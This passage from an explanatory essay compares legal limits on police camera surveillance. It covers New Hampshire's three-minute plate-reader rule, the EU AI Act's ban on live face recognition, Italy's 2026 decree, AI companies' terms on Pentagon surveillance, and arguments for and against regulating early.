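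New Hampshire has the strictest of these rules. The New Hampshire General Court's *Chapter 335* (2007) banned automated plate scanners outright. Seven years later, the state's House rejected a proposal to allow scanners if plates were kept for only three minutes, and voted 214–135 not to take up the question again that year, according to Vermont Public's *No License Plate Readers In New Hampshire, Lawmakers Rule* (2014). The legislature allowed scanners in 2016 on roughly those terms. Under the General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, police must destroy each record within three minutes and may not send it anywhere. They may keep the data on a plate if an alarm led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identified a vehicle from a missing-person or wanted-person broadcast.

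New Hampshire's limit still lets an officer catch a stolen car, because the reader compares each plate with a list as the car passes. Langley says Flock detected over 20,000 stolen cars and 1,000 missing people in July 2026, and alerts can produce many such results without a long archive. Police in the state lose the ability to search afterwards, for example for every car that passed a murder scene. Nobody has a good measure of how many cases go unsolved as a result.

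The law also limits what the device can do. A reader must not be capable of producing images of a vehicle's occupants, which would probably rule out an update like the one that gave Flock's plate readers video. A rule on permitted uses would have left that function in the camera, where a later change of policy could allow its use.

Retention rules need an exception for evidence, but a broad one can undo them. Langley says Flock's version, Evidence Mode, will let detectives preserve specific data for an active investigation. The ACLU warns that if the tool kept everything a search had scanned, it could preserve the data of the whole national network indefinitely. Even if it kept only the results, it would preserve the movements of many drivers not suspected of anything. New Hampshire's exception covers only the plate that set off the alarm and expires when the court case ends. At the other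 extreme, police in Hamburg kept the video of everybody who used certain stations during the summit.

A deletion rule also has to name embeddings, or owners can keep them. It can't prevent live alerts or recall copies that an intruder has already made.

### Forbidding a use

Moscow and Belgrade both planned to use face recognition on city cameras, with different results. Moscow had well over 100,000 cameras when it began running the software across the city in January 2020, two months after a court dismissed a challenge by the activist Alyona Popova. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. He was arrested before the citywide launch, after traveling on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and police had apparently used face recognition to find him. Russia had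 left the European human rights convention by the time of the ruling, which did not stop Moscow's system.

Serbia's interior minister announced in 2019 that Belgrade would get about 1,000 Huawei cameras with face recognition. But Serbia had a data protection law modeled on the EU's, and that November its data protection commissioner found the ministry's risk assessment inadequate. Police installed cameras but said they were not using face recognition. The ministry tried to create a legal basis through a new police law, but withdrew drafts in September 2021 and December 2022 after campaigns by groups such as the SHARE Foundation. Until then, the need for a legal basis had delayed the project even though the equipment was in place. This limit is fragile because parliament can remove it with a single vote and people on the street can't tell whether the software is running.

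The EU's AI Act also starts from a ban. Since February 2, 2025, it has prohibited police from using live face recognition and similar tools in public places, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when a system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. A shop that uses these tools to look for thieves on its own account is therefore outside the ban, though other rules apply.

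Member states may allow three exceptions:

1. Searching for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. Preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack.
3. Finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Each use needs prior approval from a judicial or independent authority. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, and two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

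London gives some idea of the drawbacks of such limits. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists hold thousands of people, while the AI Act generally allows police to look only for specific individuals, so most of the force's deployments would probably be illegal in the EU. A big city could lose several hundred arrests a year under such a ban, though officers would have caught some of those people by other means.

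The AI Act is much more lenient about searches of recordings. The European Commission's *Article 26* will require police to request authorization beforehand or within 48 hours. It exempts the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. This exemption seems to cover the typical Hamburg search, in which an investigator saw a rioter on video and wanted to identify them.

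Even this rule is not yet in force. It was due to apply on August 2, 2026, but a regulation that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new date is December 2, 2027. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards. Police can gain two or three generations of better models during the sixteen-month delay.

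The Act's ban applies to live identification but not to later identification. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (2024) examines this distinction. Both kinds compare faces in the same way, and police can learn more from a month of recordings than from one afternoon of live alerts. Police can't escape the ban by adding a short artificial delay, but the Act sets no number of hours after which a search stops being live. The ban also covers only biometric data, so it doesn't apply to a language search for a man in a purple shirt with a violin case. Even if that search finds the right man, it doesn't compare anyone's body with a reference database.

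Italy used the exceptions to bring face recognition to cameras already installed. Its rules took effect on September 30, 2026, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026). Euronews' *Riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported that Brussels had objected to an earlier draft. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) described the decree when the cabinet approved it in August, before the government published the final text. Article 8 allows live identification to prevent a grave threat or to find missing people and certain victims. Article 10 allows police to add face recognition software to existing cameras, but only after a crime and only to identify people who are already suspects. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) adds that images must be deleted after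 seven days.

Article 10 is a real restriction, since a similar rule in Hamburg would have ruled out about half of the searches, those for people the police did not already know. But to find one suspect in a station's footage, the software still has to analyze every other passenger's face. Who should approve live searches is also disputed. Il Post notes that a prosecutor authorizes them, although in comparable matters Italian law requires a judge, who is not a party to the case.

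How courts read general laws determines whether police need a specific one. In 2019, the Hamburg court accepted a broad data protection clause as a basis for the G20 database. Golla and Korenke write in *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report* that it is now widely recognized that a similar clause in Hamburg's own police law can't justify face recognition in public spaces.

### When the model's maker refuses

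In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, as Patel recounts in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Congress created that power in 2018 to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment. Under the designation, contractors such as Amazon and Google would have to keep Anthropic's models out of their Pentagon work. When Patel wrote in March, prediction markets put the chance that the designation would be reversed at 81%.

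Patel thinks the government would have had a good case for simply buying elsewhere. An army can't safely depend on a supplier that may cut it off in a crisis over its own reading of a vague term like "mass surveillance". Patel imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to switch off the military's Starlink satellite service in any war Congress had not authorized. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management.

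The Pentagon was only partly right to answer that the law already prohibits surveillance, because police can buy phone location data instead of demanding it. The privacy lawyer Anne Toomey McKenna described this to Fortune (2026) as a "gray area". An agency that bought location data on millions of people and had a model analyze it might well consider that a lawful purpose.

*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's personal view of the company's contract with the Pentagon. The contract rules out domestic mass surveillance, including through the analysis of commercially available data on Americans, but this clause does not protect foreigners. For now, OpenAI will not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and its leaders have promised to announce any change. OpenAI can build its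 own safeguards into the system and post engineers on site. Barak argues that these measures need not be perfect, because mass surveillance offers many chances to detect it.

That reasoning works for bulk monitoring but not for a search for one journalist. Barak describes a related weakness with an imagined tax agency staffed by AI. Each agent might behave well and still not detect that someone chose its audit targets for political reasons. Similarly, a model asked to find a woman in a red coat can't tell from the video whether she is a kidnapping victim or a critic of the mayor.

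A refusal may also delay a government only briefly. Patel forecasts that a government could get the same ability from an openly available model about a year later, without anyone's consent. Anyone can already download models capable of narrower camera searches, like those in Cavasin and colleagues' crime-video tests. Patel still values Anthropic's refusal because it helps establish that such surveillance is unacceptable. Lawmakers could also use the year to act.

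### Rules that wait for a measurement

Barak wants AI companies to track the risk of mass surveillance the same way they track whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A legislature could go further and impose a legal duty based on the result. The AI Act already does something like this for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, and it places extra obligations on the developer.

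There is no equally prominent example for cameras, but a rule could be simple. Suppose a town requires its police to get a judge's permission to follow people from camera to camera once the software can do it reliably. Every year, 100 volunteers each walk past ten cameras, and the requirement begins when the software reconstructs more than half of their routes. If its errors are independent, it would reach that threshold when it is right about 93% of the time at each camera. At 85% it would reconstruct about 20 routes, and at 95% about 60. Chance alone would typically shift the result by about five routes.

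Such a rule requires someone to check again, which Norfolk did not. A town that doesn't want to run tests could instead use Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb and act when a search costs a tenth of what it used to.

The restriction is awkward for the police because it starts just when the tool begins to work. That is a good reason for the threshold to trigger a permission procedure rather than a ban. The police and the vendor would also have an interest in a poor test result, so someone else should run the test. The software could improve from 85% to 95% within a few months, so an annual test could come late. The town would also be testing only its own software, not what a foreign intelligence service might run on the same cameras.

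Patel opposes broad AI regulation partly because a government can interpret terms like "threats to national security" however it wants. A limit on the share of routes that a program reconstructs is harder to reinterpret. Such a narrow rule would probably answer much of Patel's objection, since Patel favors bans on specific destructive uses and laws against a government building an AI-powered surveillance state.

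### Taking the cameras down

Removing cameras is the most secure of these limits, because no update can add a function to a camera that is gone. More than 50 communities or agencies canceled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or switched off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026, according to the campaign group DeFlock, which Watford (2026) cites. The Los Angeles police planned to stop using Flock until the company resolved their concerns about data sharing, Security Management reports. The sheriff's office in Burnet County, Texas, removed all its fixed Flock cameras because vandals had repeatedly damaged them.

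Removing cameras ends their useful functions along with the harmful ones, including alerts about missing children. Switching them off is cheaper, but Flock turned one back on in Eugene, Oregon. A town also can't remove cameras that belong to others. In Michigan, 15 lawmakers asked the state's transportation department to end an agreement that lets federal agencies put surveillance equipment on state property. Under that agreement, a driver could pass federal cameras in a town that has none of its own.

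### The case for waiting

Early limits can leave crimes unsolved. Langley told Fortune that Flock helps solve crimes every day "that would otherwise go unsolved", and elsewhere puts the number it assists with at more than a million a year. That figure is hard to believe as a measure of what the cameras add. By FBI figures, American police clear around 1.5 million violent and property crimes a year, so Flock would have had a part in most of them unless its count includes many lesser offences. Assists also include cases that police would have solved anyway. Still, Flock surely helps solve some crimes that police otherwise wouldn't, and a council that deletes data after two days can't recover it if a body is found on the fifth.

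A legislature that acts early may also write its rule for the wrong technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before language search was a practical tool, and the ban on live identification doesn't cover such searches. New Hampshire General Court's *Number Plate Scanning Device* defines a plate reader as a device on a vehicle, with an officer operating it, that reads characters. A fixed camera that recognizes cars by their dents and roof racks doesn't fit that definition. A separate state law against surveillance on public roads may cover such a camera, but the three-minute rule doesn't.

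Where the software causes wrongful stops, a better version could also prevent some of them, and a rule that freezes an old version would then do harm. Often, though, the mistake isn't the software's. In August 2026, police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint because a Flock alert linked the car to a homicide. Watford reports that a Milwaukee police employee had failed to remove an outdated alert, so even a perfect plate reader would have led to the same stop. New Hampshire's law deals with this kind of error by requiring police to update their lists daily and by not treating an alarm alone as grounds for a stop.

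A legislature can reduce the risk of a rule that targets the wrong thing by giving it an end date. New Hampshire's three-minute rule was due to expire on January 1, 2027, which made lawmakers review it after a decade. A House committee voted 15–0 to keep it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026). The bill that removed the end date became law on May 28, 2026.
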